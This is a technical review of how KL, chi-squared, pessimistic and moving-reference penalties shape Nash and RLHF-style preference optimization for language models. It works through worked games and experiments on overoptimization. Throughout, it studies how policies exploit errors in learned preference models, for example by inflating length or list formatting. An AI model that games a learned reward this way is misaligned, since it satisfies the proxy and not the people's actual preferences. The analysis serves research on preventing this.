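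Huang and colleagues prove that this slow rate can occur in reward-based training. They study Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the comparisons but has the same target as RLHF with a KL penalty. In their example, a penalty strength below about 1/(2 log n) lets DPO exploit errors in the fitted rewards, and a larger one holds it too close to μ. Its loss therefore falls only like 1/log n at any penalty strength, even though the data cover the best response well. A method with a chi-squared penalty achieves 1/√n on the same problem, so the slow rate is due to the KL penalty rather than a lack of information in the data.

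Their explanation rests on how errors carry over from μ to another policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error of the reward model on responses from π is at most

√(C(π) × the mean squared error on responses from μ).

Apart from constants, C(π) is the chi-squared divergence of π from μ. A penalty on this divergence therefore grows with the factor by which a policy can amplify the reward model's errors. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same probability ratio, π/μ, so it increases far less when π favors responses that are rare under μ. If a policy gives a response 1% of the time and μ gives it once in a million, that response adds 0.09 to the KL divergence but 100 to C(π).

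Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, changes one line of DPO so that the penalty combines KL and chi-squared. If scores range from 0 to R, this limits π/μ to about 1 + R/τ, whereas the KL penalty alone allows ratios of order e^(R/τ). χPO then has a single-policy guarantee under the Bradley–Terry model. The guarantee still contains a factor of e^(2R), and the best penalty strength depends on the coverage of the policy one hopes to match, which a developer does not know. A default strength needs no such knowledge but multiplies the error bound by a further √C. (Experiments with language models come later.)

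In the preference game, the payoffs are win rates, so their range R is 1. At Munos and colleagues' KL penalty strengths, 0.05 for RLHF and 0.008 for the game, the two limits are equal when the RLHF scores have a range of 6.25. A score difference that large already corresponds to a predicted win rate of 99.8%. Doubling the range of the scores squares the limit for RLHF but doesn't change the limit for the game.

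Huang and colleagues' combined penalty would lower the game's limit at τ = 0.008 from 10^54 to 126 times μ's probability. If μ uses some style in one response out of 10,000, the equilibrium could use it at most 1.3% of the time, even if everyone preferred it. The shift would also grow, because an opponent that always gives y would incur a penalty on the order of τ/μ(y) instead of τ log(1/μ(y)). Someone who wants the exact equilibrium would have to reduce τ much further.

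Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a single-policy guarantee for general preferences, which fits the example with A, B and C above. But they also show that an iterative self-play version of χPO can find an approximate equilibrium under a "local" coverage condition, which is stronger than single-policy coverage but much weaker than unilateral coverage. This is compatible with Cui and Du's proof because theirs concerns the worst case, and a particular game may need less coverage.

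The argument for chi-squared also depends on μ having generated the compared responses. When the responses come from other models, as in UltraFeedback, C(π) no longer measures how well the data cover π. The same argument would then be a reason to measure distance from the mixture of models that produced the data, but that mixture may be a poor policy to stay close to.

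## Can pessimism replace the KL penalty?

Gupta and colleagues call the KL penalty "a blunt tool". They agree that training has to guard against errors in P̂, but they want the protection to depend on where P̂ is uncertain. They propose *pessimism*, which evaluates every policy under the least favourable preference model that still fits the data. In the earlier game with one doubtful response, a pessimistic method could reject the predicted win rate of 70% if few comparisons supported it and accept it if many did.

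### An opponent who can answer anything

The simplest version is Ye and colleagues' method for fixed datasets without its KL penalty. It solves

max over π of min over π′ and over candidates P of P(π ≻ π′).

where the *candidates* are the preference models that fit the data nearly as well as P̂ does, P* among them. Gupta and colleagues use three responses to show how this can go wrong. The data establish that everyone prefers A to B, but no comparison includes C. The candidates therefore allow C any win rate from 0 to 100% against the other two.

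Always answering A has a worst-case win rate of zero, even though a cautious method should presumably answer A. This is because the opponent may answer C, and in some candidate model C always beats A. The table gives the lowest win rate under any candidate model.

| Policy | Opponent answers A | Opponent answers C | Worst case | Worst case if the opponent cannot answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
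| Always C | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| A or C with equal probability | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The even mixture of A and C has the best worst-case win rate of any policy. Suppose a policy gives A with probability a and C with probability c. If the opponent always answers A and A always beats C, the policy's win rate is a/2, all from ties. If the opponent always answers C and C beats everything else, the win rate is c/2. Since a + c is at most 1, the smaller of these two rates is at most 1/4, and it equals 1/4 only when a = c = 1/2. The pessimistic policy therefore gives C half the time, even though the data contain nothing about C.

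If people in fact always prefer A to C, an opponent who always answers A beats this policy 75% of the time. (Gupta and colleagues' formula would give 100%, because it counts a tie between two A answers as a win for the opponent.)

Comparisons of A with C reduce the harm, but they may not reduce how often the policy gives C. If they narrowed C's possible win rate against A to between 45% and 55%, the policy would still give C half the time, but A would beat the policy at most 52.5% of the time. Plain pessimism is therefore safe under unilateral coverage, which real text datasets are unlikely to provide.

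Pessimism about rewards does not fail this way. The least favourable reward model gives C a low score, which hurts policies that answer C but not the policy that always answers A. The failure comes from the opponent, not from the pairwise format. If preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model but an opponent could still answer C, some candidate model would score C far above A, and the even mixture would again be the solution.

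### An opponent who has to stay within the data

Gupta and colleagues address this by limiting the opponent to responses that the data cover. In the example, the opponent can then answer only A or B, and the solution is to always answer A, as the last column of the table shows.

For text, they define coverage by how much the candidates disagree. The data policy is the one that generated the compared responses. A set of policies is covered with constant M if, for any two policies in the set and any two candidates, the candidates' mean squared disagreement on pairs of responses from those policies is at most M times their mean squared disagreement on pairs from the data policy. A set always meets this condition if none of its policies gives any response more than √M times as often as the data policy does. Other sets may meet it too, if the preference model generalizes well from the data to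 their policies' responses.

The resulting policy, which one might call the restricted pessimistic equilibrium, satisfies

P*(π ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 − 2√(Mε)

for every covered opponent π′, where ε is the largest average disagreement between two candidates on pairs from the data policy. The proof compares π with the policy ρ that would be the exact equilibrium of P* if both players had to stay covered. Since P* is one of the candidates, π's true win rate is at least its worst-case win rate, which is at least as high as ρ's because π maximizes it. And ρ's worst case cannot be far below one half, because ρ truly wins at least half the time against covered opponents and no candidate disagrees much with P* about those matches.

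The guarantee is weak unless the candidates nearly agree. If they differ by one percentage point on average and a covered policy may double the data policy's probabilities, so that M is 4, the guaranteed win rate is only 10%. The square of a difference between two probabilities never exceeds the difference itself, so a tighter step in the proof can remove the factor of 2 and raise the guarantee to 30%. Even with this change, guaranteeing 45% against opponents that may multiply the data policy's probabilities by ten would require an average disagreement below 0.0025 percentage points.

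More importantly, the guarantee doesn't cover opponents outside the data. If people would prefer C, the policy in the example still always answers A and loses to C. Huang and colleagues proved that no method can do well in general when the data cover only the equilibrium, and the restricted game avoids this result by guaranteeing less. Like the KL penalty, it can miss better responses, but a response now has to be common or predictable in the comparison data instead of common under μ. This is a considerable improvement when other models wrote the compared responses, as in UltraFeedback. When μ wrote them, the main gain comes from using what the preference model can infer about unfamiliar responses.

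The result is also a different target from both the exact equilibrium of P̂ and the regularized one, even with a perfect optimizer. Gupta and colleagues include KL penalties in their general objective but not in their proof.

### How P3O works

Nobody can search over all candidate models and covered opponents for a language model, so Gupta and colleagues approximate the game with an algorithm called Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization, or P3O. It trains a policy, which starts at μ, and a preference model, which starts at P̂. Each training step does the following:

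1. It forms an opponent by mixing a moving average of the policy's past versions with the data policy. A parameter α sets the data policy's weight.
2. It estimates the policy's win rate against this opponent with the current preference model.
3. It adjusts the policy to raise that win rate, minus a KL penalty for leaving μ.
4. It adjusts the preference model to lower the same win rate, with a penalty of strength λ for changing P̂'s predictions on pairs from the data policy.
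5. It moves the average 0.25% of the way toward the new policy.

The fourth step replaces the set of candidates. The preference model can be changed to disfavor the policy's responses as long as its predictions on familiar responses hardly change. A policy can therefore move far from μ with little penalty if disfavoring its new responses would make the model's predictions contradict the data.

But λ has to be tuned, much as τ does. The fourth step doesn't depend on the number of comparisons used to train P̂, so λ has to reflect that number too. Gupta and colleagues tried seven values between 1 and 64 for summarization and chose 32.

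In the derivation, the restriction on the opponent also becomes a KL penalty, which grows with the opponent's distance from a mixture of μ and the data policy. If μ generated the data, this is the opponent's half of the penalty that Munos and colleagues use. In the language-model experiments its strength was 0.00001, or 1/800 of Munos and colleagues' τ. An opponent could choose a text with a probability of 10^−100 under μ and incur a penalty of only 0.002, so a penalty this weak would restrict almost nothing. In practice the opponent stays near familiar responses because the algorithm uses the moving average as the opponent instead of searching for the best one. A fixed opponent can only be easier to beat than the best one, so the algorithm's objective overestimates how well the policy would do in the intended game.

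### Does P3O aim at a different equilibrium?

Gupta and colleagues set α to zero in the language-model experiments, so the opponent was the moving average alone. They do not discuss a consequence of this choice. If training settles, the average becomes identical to the policy. A policy wins exactly half the time against itself under any preference model whose predictions for the two orderings sum to one. Moving the preference model away from P̂ therefore cannot lower the policy's win rate, and the penalty returns the model to P̂. The policy is then a best reply to itself under P̂ with a KL penalty of 0.00001, which is the ordinary regularized equilibrium of P̂ with almost no regularization.

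So with α at zero, pessimism changes the path of training more than its target. The preference model can penalize only what the policy has recently started to do more often than its moving average. This may slow overoptimization for a long time. The pull back toward P̂ is also very weak for text that μ almost never produces, so some pessimism about such text could last for an entire training run. But the argument gives no reason to expect pessimism to prevent overoptimization if training continues indefinitely.

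A positive α would keep some pessimism permanently, because the opponent would always differ from the policy. Gupta and colleagues say that α makes no difference in their experiments because μ and the data policy are similar. That is true of their starting objective, which mixes μ with the data policy. But in the algorithm, the moving average replaces μ and drifts away from the data policy during training. They tried four positive values of α for summarization, but report results with α = 0.

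### Small games and language models

Gupta and colleagues first solved the game by brute force for three responses, drawing 500 pairs and varying the third response's frequency from 0 to 20%. Here they did use a positive α of 0.1. When people disliked the rare response, the pessimistic method did consistently well, especially when that response hardly ever appeared. When people liked it, a method without pessimism sometimes did better, because even a few comparisons could reveal the response's quality. The setup somewhat favours pessimism, because the researchers used the true preferences to choose the smallest set of candidates that contained them, and their measure of success ignored opponents that gave a response with a data probability below 5%.

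They then trained language models on two tasks. For summarizing Reddit posts, the policy had 770 million parameters and the preference model 3 billion. For giving helpful answers in a dialogue, both had 8 billion. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the results, comparing each pair in both orders. They compared P3O with DPO, with REINFORCE, which maximizes a learned reward, and with PRPO, a version of P3O that uses a reward model. They also compared it with Munos and colleagues' Nash-EMA, which plays against a moving average of its past policies but keeps P̂ fixed. Comparing P3O with Nash-EMA therefore comes fairly close to isolating the effect of pessimism, although their KL penalties may differ.

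On summarization, P3O and PRPO reached the highest win rates against μ and did not decline with further training, while REINFORCE and Nash-EMA levelled off lower and DPO got worse. REINFORCE did better than the pessimistic methods on the learned score but worse according to Gemini. With KL penalties of 0.01 and 0.001, it overoptimized the learned score, as its learned win rate stayed close to 100% while Gemini's assessment kept falling.

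Length explains part of the difference. Models trained with REINFORCE, DPO and Nash-EMA wrote summaries much longer than those in the data, while those trained with P3O and PRPO settled near the average length of the human-preferred summaries. Gemini was instructed to judge as a rater who prefers "very short and high quality summaries". A judge without that instruction might have found a smaller difference.

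On the dialogue task, Nash-EMA's responses were 40–50% longer than P3O's, and it formatted more than half of them as lists. REINFORCE used lists almost every time. In one exchange a user thanks the assistant for a link to photos of a lake. P3O's model replies that the user is welcome, and Nash-EMA's writes a paragraph about the Caspian Sea. (Gupta and colleagues say that they picked the examples by hand.)

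Yet Nash-EMA did about as well as P3O against μ on this task, and P3O did not beat it head to head under the default prompt, in which Gemini judged only which response was more helpful. When Gemini was told to prefer helpful responses that were not overly verbose, P3O and PRPO won far more often against Nash-EMA. The researchers take this as evidence that pessimism makes a policy robust when the judge's preferences differ from those of the preference model used in training.

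But the experiment can't settle whether the long answers exploit an error in P̂ or give people something they like, because no people rated the responses. Gemini agreed with the preference model under the default prompt, which didn't mention length, while the second prompt named the trait on which the policies differed most. Bharadwaj and colleagues' findings give some support to each explanation, since chat models shared many of the preference models' biases but people often liked lists too. The experiment does show that pessimism keeps length and formatting closer to those in the data, and that it can do so over 10,000 to 20,000 training steps with almost no KL penalty. DPO and REINFORCE deteriorated badly at penalties that small.

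If REINFORCE stayed closer to μ than P3O did while inflating its summaries, this would be direct evidence that KL divergence measures the wrong thing. Gupta and colleagues report this for summarization in their main text, but in the caption of the relevant plot they state that the pessimistic methods had consistently lower divergence.

### Pessimism together with a KL penalty

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses pessimism but keeps the KL penalty on both players. An adversary chooses both the opponent, which is not restricted to covered responses, and the preference model. It can choose any preference model whose KL divergence from P̂, summed over all pairs of responses, is at most ρ. The developer chooses ρ, for instance from the amount of data or from how much annotators disagree.

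All pairs share this one budget, so a pair that nobody has compared gets no more allowance for error than a pair with a thousand comparisons. In the example with A, B and C, suppose P̂ gives C an even chance against both of the others. With a modest ρ and no KL penalty, the solution again answers C half the time. If μ seldom gives C, a strong enough KL penalty prevents this, so the penalty serves the purpose that Gupta and colleagues assign to the restricted opponent.

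The algorithm also depends on the penalty, because weakening it makes the pessimistic solution harder to find. The exact problem is hard to solve in general, so Ahmed and colleagues solve an easier one whose value may be up to ρ/(4τ) too low, given the curvature their convergence proof requires. For ρ = 0.01, this bound rises from 0.025 at τ = 0.1 to 0.31 at τ = 0.008. The gap disappears under a further condition.

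Ahmed and colleagues compared the method with Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD. The method had a better worst case on every prompt of an artificial game, and outside judges preferred its summaries in five of six configurations. Ahmed and colleagues caution that these experiments illustrate the method but do not verify its guarantee.

### Caution about bad matches instead of bad predictions

Horwitz and colleagues also describe their method as robust to uncertainty, but in a different sense. Pessimism considers several preference models that might be right, whereas their risk-sensitive game uses a single preference model and accounts for how a response's chance of being preferred varies with the opposing response.

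Suppose one response has a 60% chance against everything the opponent might say, and another has 90% against half of the opponent's responses and 30% against the rest. Both have a win rate of 60%, so the ordinary game treats them alike. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with a risk measure. One choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst matches only. If "worst" means the lower half, the steady response still scores 60% and the uneven one scores 30%. The fixed point keeps its form, with the risk measure R in place of the win rate:

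π(y) = μ(y) exp(R(y, π)/τ) / Z.

At τ = 0.1, the difference of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the steady response by about 20. This would change the target even if P̂ were perfect. Horwitz and colleagues also consider risk across prompts and risk across groups such as annotators. Risk across prompts affects only the course of training in their setting, not each prompt's equilibrium, but risk across groups moves the equilibrium.

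The new target offers little protection against errors in P̂. If P̂ wrongly gives a response a 70% chance against every alternative, the response looks especially safe because no alternative seems likely to beat it. In a game with only two responses, the risk measure doesn't change the equilibrium. If A beats B with probability 1/2 + d, A's chance of winning exceeds B's by d whichever response the opponent gives. Horwitz and colleagues require that adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the risk measure, so the gap stays at d. The method would therefore not correct for the overrated response in the earlier two-response game.

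Pessimism may also miss some of the disasters it is meant to prevent. A win probability cannot fall below zero, so a response that everyone finds slightly worse than the alternative scores the same as one that everyone finds horrifying.

The risk measure does not remove the need for a penalty either. The convergence theorem requires τ to exceed 2d, where d now stands for the amount by which the risk measure can distort the game. With n comparisons, the KL divergence between the learned policy and the risk-sensitive equilibrium of P* shrinks like 1/n, but the bound contains a factor of 1/(τ − 2d)². For some games and risk measures, d is negative, and risk sensitivity then reinforces the penalty.

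Horwitz and colleagues tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. A policy won a comparison only if one model ranked its response higher and another rated it safer. On the worst eighth of randomly chosen prompts, the best risk-sensitive version won 37.1% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the best comparable baseline without risk sensitivity. Each evaluation used 100 prompts, so the worst eighth is about a dozen. The standard deviations were between 8 and 10 points.

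The gains varied a good deal across the five risk-sensitive versions, though the paper calls the results "unambiguous". Averaged over four kinds of prompt, the best version raised the win rate on the worst quarter of prompts by 5.0 points over the strongest baseline. The other four raised it by 0.2 to 2.0 points, but all did slightly or moderately worse than the baseline on prompts with low-severity safety problems. All the methods trained by self-play used the same settings, so these runs don't show whether risk sensitivity would allow a weaker KL penalty.

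## Do moving references and early stopping settle the matter?

A method can apply a KL penalty at every step of training and still approach the exact equilibrium of P̂ by measuring the penalty from a *moving reference*, a recent version of the policy, instead of from μ. Other methods use no penalty but stop after a few rounds, before the policy has moved very far. In both cases, the method's stated target is a poor predictor of how far the finished policy will be from μ.

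### How a moving reference reaches the exact equilibrium

The scheme has three steps:

1. Solve the game with a KL penalty toward the current reference, which is μ at the start.
2. Make the solution the new reference.
3. Repeat with the same P̂.

Wang and colleagues use this scheme. They prove in Lemma 3.3 that if a stage's solution is not an exact equilibrium, the next solution is strictly closer to the nearest one, measured by KL(π\*‖π). If it is an exact equilibrium, further stages leave it unchanged. They conclude in Theorem 3.4 that the solutions converge to an exact equilibrium from any initial reference policy that gives every response some probability.

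An inequality from the section on the fixed point explains why this works. There, a regularized equilibrium π satisfied KL(π‖μ) ≤ KL(π\*‖μ) − KL(π\*‖π). If π_k is the solution of stage k, its reference is π_(k−1), and the inequality becomes

KL(π\*‖π_k) ≤ KL(π\*‖π_(k−1)) − KL(π_k‖π_(k−1)).

Each stage therefore reduces the distance to every exact equilibrium by at least the length of the step. The step lengths sum to at most KL(π\*‖μ), so they shrink toward zero. A policy that gives every response positive probability and no longer changes must be an exact equilibrium, because a stage changes the odds between any two responses whose win rates differ.

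In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) prove convergence for the same scheme. They assume, as Chen and colleagues do in their theorem for training without a penalty, that some exact equilibrium uses every response μ can produce. This rules out a majority winner. The penalty strength can vary between stages and never has to approach zero.

This can save a lot of computation, because a game with a weak penalty takes longer to solve. Under Liu and colleagues' bound, reducing the KL distance to a stage's solution tenfold takes about 230 steps at τ = 0.1 and about 5,800 at τ = 0.02. Several stages with a strong penalty can therefore take fewer steps than one stage with a weak penalty. But these fast rates apply within a stage, and the sequence of stages is only proven to converge eventually.

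Liu and colleagues call the result "robust alignment", but the policy is robust only to opponents, not to errors in the preferences that define the game. They also note that the approach has helped train strong game-playing programs, citing Perolat and colleagues' 2022 system for the board game Stratego. The rules of Stratego determine who has won, so the training payoffs are correct, whereas a preference model's payoffs may be wrong.

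### Five stages of the two-response game

In the earlier game with one doubtful response, μ(C) = 0.001 and P̂ predicts that C beats A 70% of the time. Each stage multiplies the odds of C by exp(0.2/τ), which is 7.4 at τ = 0.1. The last two columns of the table show the policy's true win rate against an opponent that always answers A. If P̂ is wrong, C beats A only 10% of the time.

| Stage | Probability of C | KL from μ | KL from previous policy | Win rate if P̂ is wrong | Win rate if P̂ is right |
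|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.497 | 0.501 |
| 2 | 5.2% | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.479 | 0.510 |
| 3 | 29% | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.385 | 0.558 |
| 4 | 75% | 4.61 | 0.45 | 0.200 | 0.650 |
| 5 | 96% | 6.43 | 0.16 | 0.117 | 0.691 |

Setting τ = 0.1 kept C at 0.7% permanently when the reference was fixed, but C takes over within five stages when the reference moves and τ stays the same. In the fifth stage, the penalty for leaving the previous reference is only 0.016, while the penalty measured from μ would be 0.64.

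The policy after five stages is the same as the regularized equilibrium at τ = 0.02 with a fixed reference. In this game, n stages at strength τ always give the same policy as one stage at τ/n. The penalty therefore limits how fast the policy moves away from the original reference, but not how far it eventually moves. With a penalty ten times as strong, at τ = 1, reaching the same policy would take 50 stages instead of 5.

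Something similar holds for any preferences. Multiplying the fixed points of n stages together gives

π_n(y) = μ(y) exp(n P̂(y ≻ π̄)/τ) / Z,

where π̄ is the average of the n solutions. The last policy is thus the best reply to π̄ under a penalty of strength τ/n, measured from the original μ. The influence of μ fades as the stages accumulate, except on the odds between equally good responses, such as two wordings of one answer.

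### Keeping a fixed reference as well

A method can use a moving reference and still keep the safeguard. Tiapkin and colleagues penalize distance from the fixed reference μ with strength τ and distance from the previous stage's solution with strength τ′. Their method converges to the regularized equilibrium for μ and τ. They note this difference from Liu and colleagues' method.

The moving penalty is meant to stabilize training. Tiapkin and colleagues could prove that plain self-play converges for a parameterized policy, such as a neural network, only when the penalty is strong enough. Adding a moving penalty of strength τ′ to the fixed one of strength τ makes the total penalty in each stage stronger without changing the final target. Each stage divides the KL distance to that target by at least 1 + τ/(2τ′), apart from an error from solving the stages inexactly. If the two penalties are equally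 strong, a tenfold reduction takes about six stages. If the moving penalty is ten times as strong as the fixed one, as in one of their artificial games, it takes up to 47. The bound also multiplies a measure of the error in each stage by 2/τ², which is about 31,000 at τ = 0.008, so a weak fixed penalty requires solving each stage very accurately.

In the two-response game with both strengths at 0.1, the probability of C is 0.27% after one stage, 0.45% after two and 0.57% after three. With further stages it approaches 0.73% but never exceeds it. Whether a method keeps the safeguard depends on whether any of its penalties still uses the original μ at the end of training.

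### What the resets do in practice

*RSPO* argues that Wang and colleagues' method in effect follows multiplicative weights, the update without a penalty, because it keeps resetting the reference. This describes their language-model version well. In Theorem 3.4, each stage ends in an equilibrium between two players who both adapt. To save memory, the practical version trains only one player. It keeps the opponent fixed during a stage, and after a set number of iterations it replaces both the opponent and the reference with the current policy. If such a stage runs to completion, its solution is

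π_k(y) = π_(k−1)(y) exp(P̂(y ≻ π_(k−1))/τ) / Z,

which is one step of multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 1/τ.

The shortcut makes no difference in the two-response game, where C's advantage over A is the same against every opponent, but it matters when preferences cycle. The next table gives the best opponent's win rate against the policy in the earlier rock-paper-scissors game, with μ = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and τ = 0.1.

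| Stages completed | Both players adapt | Opponent fixed during each stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 1 | 59.9% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.8% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 50.8% | 74.3% |

When both players adapt, the policy quickly becomes hard to beat. With a fixed opponent, it overshoots, and after two stages it plays paper 99% of the time. A stronger penalty makes the steps smaller, but at any strength each completed stage moves the policy farther from the even mixture in KL divergence. Wang and colleagues state in Theorem 3.7 that the method still converges when the resets follow a fixed schedule. This game is a counterexample to that claim if the opponent also stays fixed between resets.

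The two versions have the same consequence for the dispute over targets. Whether or not the policy converges, no lasting penalty keeps it near μ.

### Early stopping

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), the unregularized baseline in *RSPO*, uses multiplicative weights openly. Suppose it runs for T rounds with learning rate η. If each round reaches its intended update, the result is

π_T(y) = μ(y) exp(ηT P̂(y ≻ π̄)) / Z,

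where π̄ is now the average of the policies that began each round. This is the best reply to π̄ under a penalty of strength 1/(ηT). Stopping after T rounds therefore limits the change in the odds between two responses to a factor of e^(ηT), just as a fixed penalty limits it to e^(1/τ). At η = 10, SPPO would go through exactly the same policies as in the table of five stages above, and a developer who stopped after two rounds would get the regularized equilibrium at τ = 0.05.

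The two limits can be similar, as they are with the settings that Nan and colleagues used for INPO. INPO has a fixed reference, and they used τ = 0.0025 and a learning rate of 1/0.0075, or about 133. In a game with two responses, three exact rounds would move the log-odds 70% of the way from μ to the regularized equilibrium, giving the same policy as fully solving the game at τ = 0.0036. Without the penalty, three rounds would reach the penalized method's target, the regularized equilibrium at τ = 0.0025.

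After three rounds, the penalty has hardly affected the result. After 30, it would matter a great deal, because the penalized run would still be at its target while the run without a penalty would have reached the policy for τ = 0.00025. A real network does not make exact updates, but the calculation shows that choosing the number of rounds implicitly chooses the target. Nan and colleagues ran three rounds, Wang and colleagues three or four, and Liu and colleagues up to 42 iterations. A proof of convergence to the exact equilibrium applies only to the limit of a run, and a developer may stop after three rounds.

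Early stopping gives a weaker guarantee than the penalty, though. A policy stopped partway along a cycle lacks the guarantee that the regularized equilibrium has against opponents no farther from μ than itself. It can also be very easy to beat, as the fixed-opponent column for rock-paper-scissors shows.

It is also hard to know when to stop. In the two-response game, the win rate that P̂ predicts against A rises at every stage, whether P̂ is right or wrong, so the developer needs some other measure of quality. The best stopping point can depend on which measure the developer chooses. *RSPO* extended SPPO to nine rounds with PairRM as the preference model and evaluated each round on AlpacaEval 2.0. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for response length, peaked at 29.2% in round 3 and fell to 24.5% by round 9, while the raw win rate peaked at 31.0% in round 6. Average response length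 nearly doubled over the nine rounds.

A developer would have stopped after three rounds if correcting for length and after six otherwise. The decline looks like overoptimization, and *RSPO* interprets it that way. But the experiment split its prompts into three subsets, one per round, so rounds after the third presumably reused prompts, which may explain some of the decline.

### New human comparisons at each stage

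A moving reference is easier to defend if P̂ is updated too. Suppose that after each stage the developer asks people to compare responses from the new policy and retrains P̂ on their answers. P̂ then has data on the current policy's responses, and the penalty keeps the next policy close to those responses.

In the two-response game at τ = 0.1, suppose people judge 1,000 pairs of responses from the current policy at each stage. (C could be a style that occurs across many similar prompts.) About two of these pairs would contain both A and C under μ, and about 15 would after the first stage, when C has reached 0.7%.

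If people really choose C only 10% of the time, C would win one or two of the 15 comparisons, but P̂ predicts ten or eleven. If retraining corrects the prediction to 10%, the next stage divides the odds of C by 55 instead of multiplying them by 7.4. The policy never produces C more than 0.7% of the time, and its true win rate against A never falls below 0.497. If P̂ was right, the new comparisons confirm it, and after five stages the policy wins 69% of the time. No single τ with a fixed reference and a fixed P̂ did well in both cases.

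This works only if the stages are small enough. At τ = 0.02, C would reach 96% in the first stage, before people had compared it with A more than a couple of times. A penalty that only slows training is therefore useful when new human judgements arrive along the way, but it merely delays the result when P̂ stays the same.

The experiments with these methods mostly don't test this condition. Wang and colleagues trained their preference model before self-play began, and *RSPO* relied on existing ones. Nan and colleagues collected new labels on new responses in every round, but from an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. If such a model overrates C, it will keep doing so however many new pairs it labels. In an ablation by Wang and colleagues, a moving reference gave better results than a fixed one. This supports moving farther from μ with their preference model, but it doesn't show what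 new human labels would add.

New comparisons also correct overrated responses better than underrated ones, because underrated responses become rarer and people seldom get to judge them. Suppose P̂ predicts that C beats A only 30% of the time, while people would choose C 90% of the time. The first stage lowers C's probability from 0.1% to 0.014%, leaving only about a one-in-four chance that any of the next 1,000 pairs compares C with A. Nan and colleagues' lower bound for INPO, described earlier, rests on a similar problem. The developer would have to look for underrated responses deliberately.

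New comparisons also don't help with qualities that annotators can't see or aren't asked about. If μ reliably avoids some rare but serious mistake, each stage may make that mistake slightly more likely, and the resulting policy then becomes the reference for the next stage. A developer who values μ for such reasons could still use a moving reference to stabilize training, but would also need to keep a penalty for moving away from the original μ, as Tiapkin and colleagues do.

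## Which target gives better models in experiments?

Experiments with language models compare training methods, so they compare the two equilibria only indirectly. *RSPO* reports that adding a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy improved the models from a method that had none, at least according to automatic judges. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues got better models with a moving reference than with a fixed one. These results are compatible, because the runs were short and none was shown to reach its target.

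### Adding a penalty to SPPO

*RSPO* makes the most direct comparison. It takes SPPO, the unpenalized self-play method from the previous section, and adds a loss term that penalizes distance from the original model. Both versions learn from PairRM, the 0.4-billion-parameter preference model, on UltraFeedback prompts. After three rounds, AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers the model's answers to its own. The table gives length-controlled win rates and average response lengths in characters.

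| Base model | SPPO | SPPO with a penalty | Length, SPPO | Length with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 35.4% | 2,163 | 2,286 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 38.8% | 43.7% | 2,066 | 2,504 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 50.5% | 51.8% | 2,471 | 2,443 |

The gain on Gemma is weak evidence because two runs of SPPO can differ by more. On Mistral-7B, SPPO's first round scored 24.8% in the published results and 26.4% in *RSPO*'s replication.

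The tuning also favoured the penalty, because the researchers chose its type and strength separately for each base model but ran SPPO with its default settings. On Mistral-7B, they combined two penalties with strengths of 0.1 and 0.5. Lowering the first to 0.01 reduced the win rate from 35.4% to 32.2%, erasing almost half of the gain over SPPO. A similar search over SPPO's learning rate might have closed part of the gap.

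SPPO is not a very strong baseline either. SimPO, which trains on a fixed set of comparisons and uses no reference policy, scored 32.1% with Mistral-7B. So the lack of a reference policy can't fully explain why SPPO scored only 28.5%.

*RSPO* also reports gains on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, two other benchmarks that use chat models as judges. The difference almost disappears on ArmoRM, a reward model that rates several aspects of an answer. The penalized Mistral model scored 0.719 overall and SPPO scored 0.716, but SPPO was slightly ahead on honesty and helpfulness.

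### Does the penalty prevent overoptimization?

The best evidence that it does comes from the nine-round replication of SPPO described in the previous section. The length-controlled win rate peaked in round 3, declined slowly to 28.0% in round 6, and then dropped to 22.9% in round 8. A run with the KL penalty held up better in the later rounds that *RSPO* plots. But the paper's table of the nine rounds doesn't include PairRM's own scores, so we can't confirm that the learned score kept rising while quality fell, which is what distinguishes overoptimization from a breakdown in training.

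The gains in round 3 need a different explanation, because SPPO had not yet started to decline. The penalized Mistral model did better than the published SPPO model by GPT-4 Turbo's preferences and also by PairRM's, which favored it 57% of the time on held-out prompts. This suggests that the penalty did not help mainly by keeping the policy from exploiting PairRM's errors, since PairRM would then be expected to favor the unpenalized model.

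The response lengths don't fit the safeguard explanation either. The original Mistral model's responses average 1,676 characters, so a penalty that keeps the policy close to that model should shorten responses. But the penalized versions of Mistral and LLaMA wrote longer responses than the SPPO versions, and on Mistral a stronger KL penalty made them longer still.

A rough calculation shows how far the result is from what the theory predicts. With the KL penalty, *RSPO*'s loss for a response y is

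[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η(P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)]² + λ[log(π(y)/μ(y))]²,

where π_t is the policy at the start of the round, η the learning rate and λ the strength of the penalty. (The strength λ is on a different scale from τ. If training settles, it does so at the regularized equilibrium for τ = λ/η.)

If each round minimizes this loss for each response in a two-response game, SPPO, which has no second term, shifts the log-odds by the same amount s every round, or 3s after three rounds. At λ = 0.5, the strength the researchers chose for the KL penalty alone, each round adds s and then divides the total by 1.5, so the shifts after one, two and three rounds are about 0.7s, 1.1s and 1.4s. The penalized policy should therefore end up between SPPO's first and second rounds, which scored 24.8% and 26.9%. The model trained with this penalty scored 34.2%, higher than SPPO in any of its nine rounds.

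So the penalty seems to have improved the optimization in some way that exact updates don't capture. It may dampen noise, since each update relies on PairRM's comparisons among only five responses per prompt. *RSPO* suggests that the reference policy provides stable guidance and reduces the effect of PairRM's inaccuracies, but it doesn't test these explanations separately.

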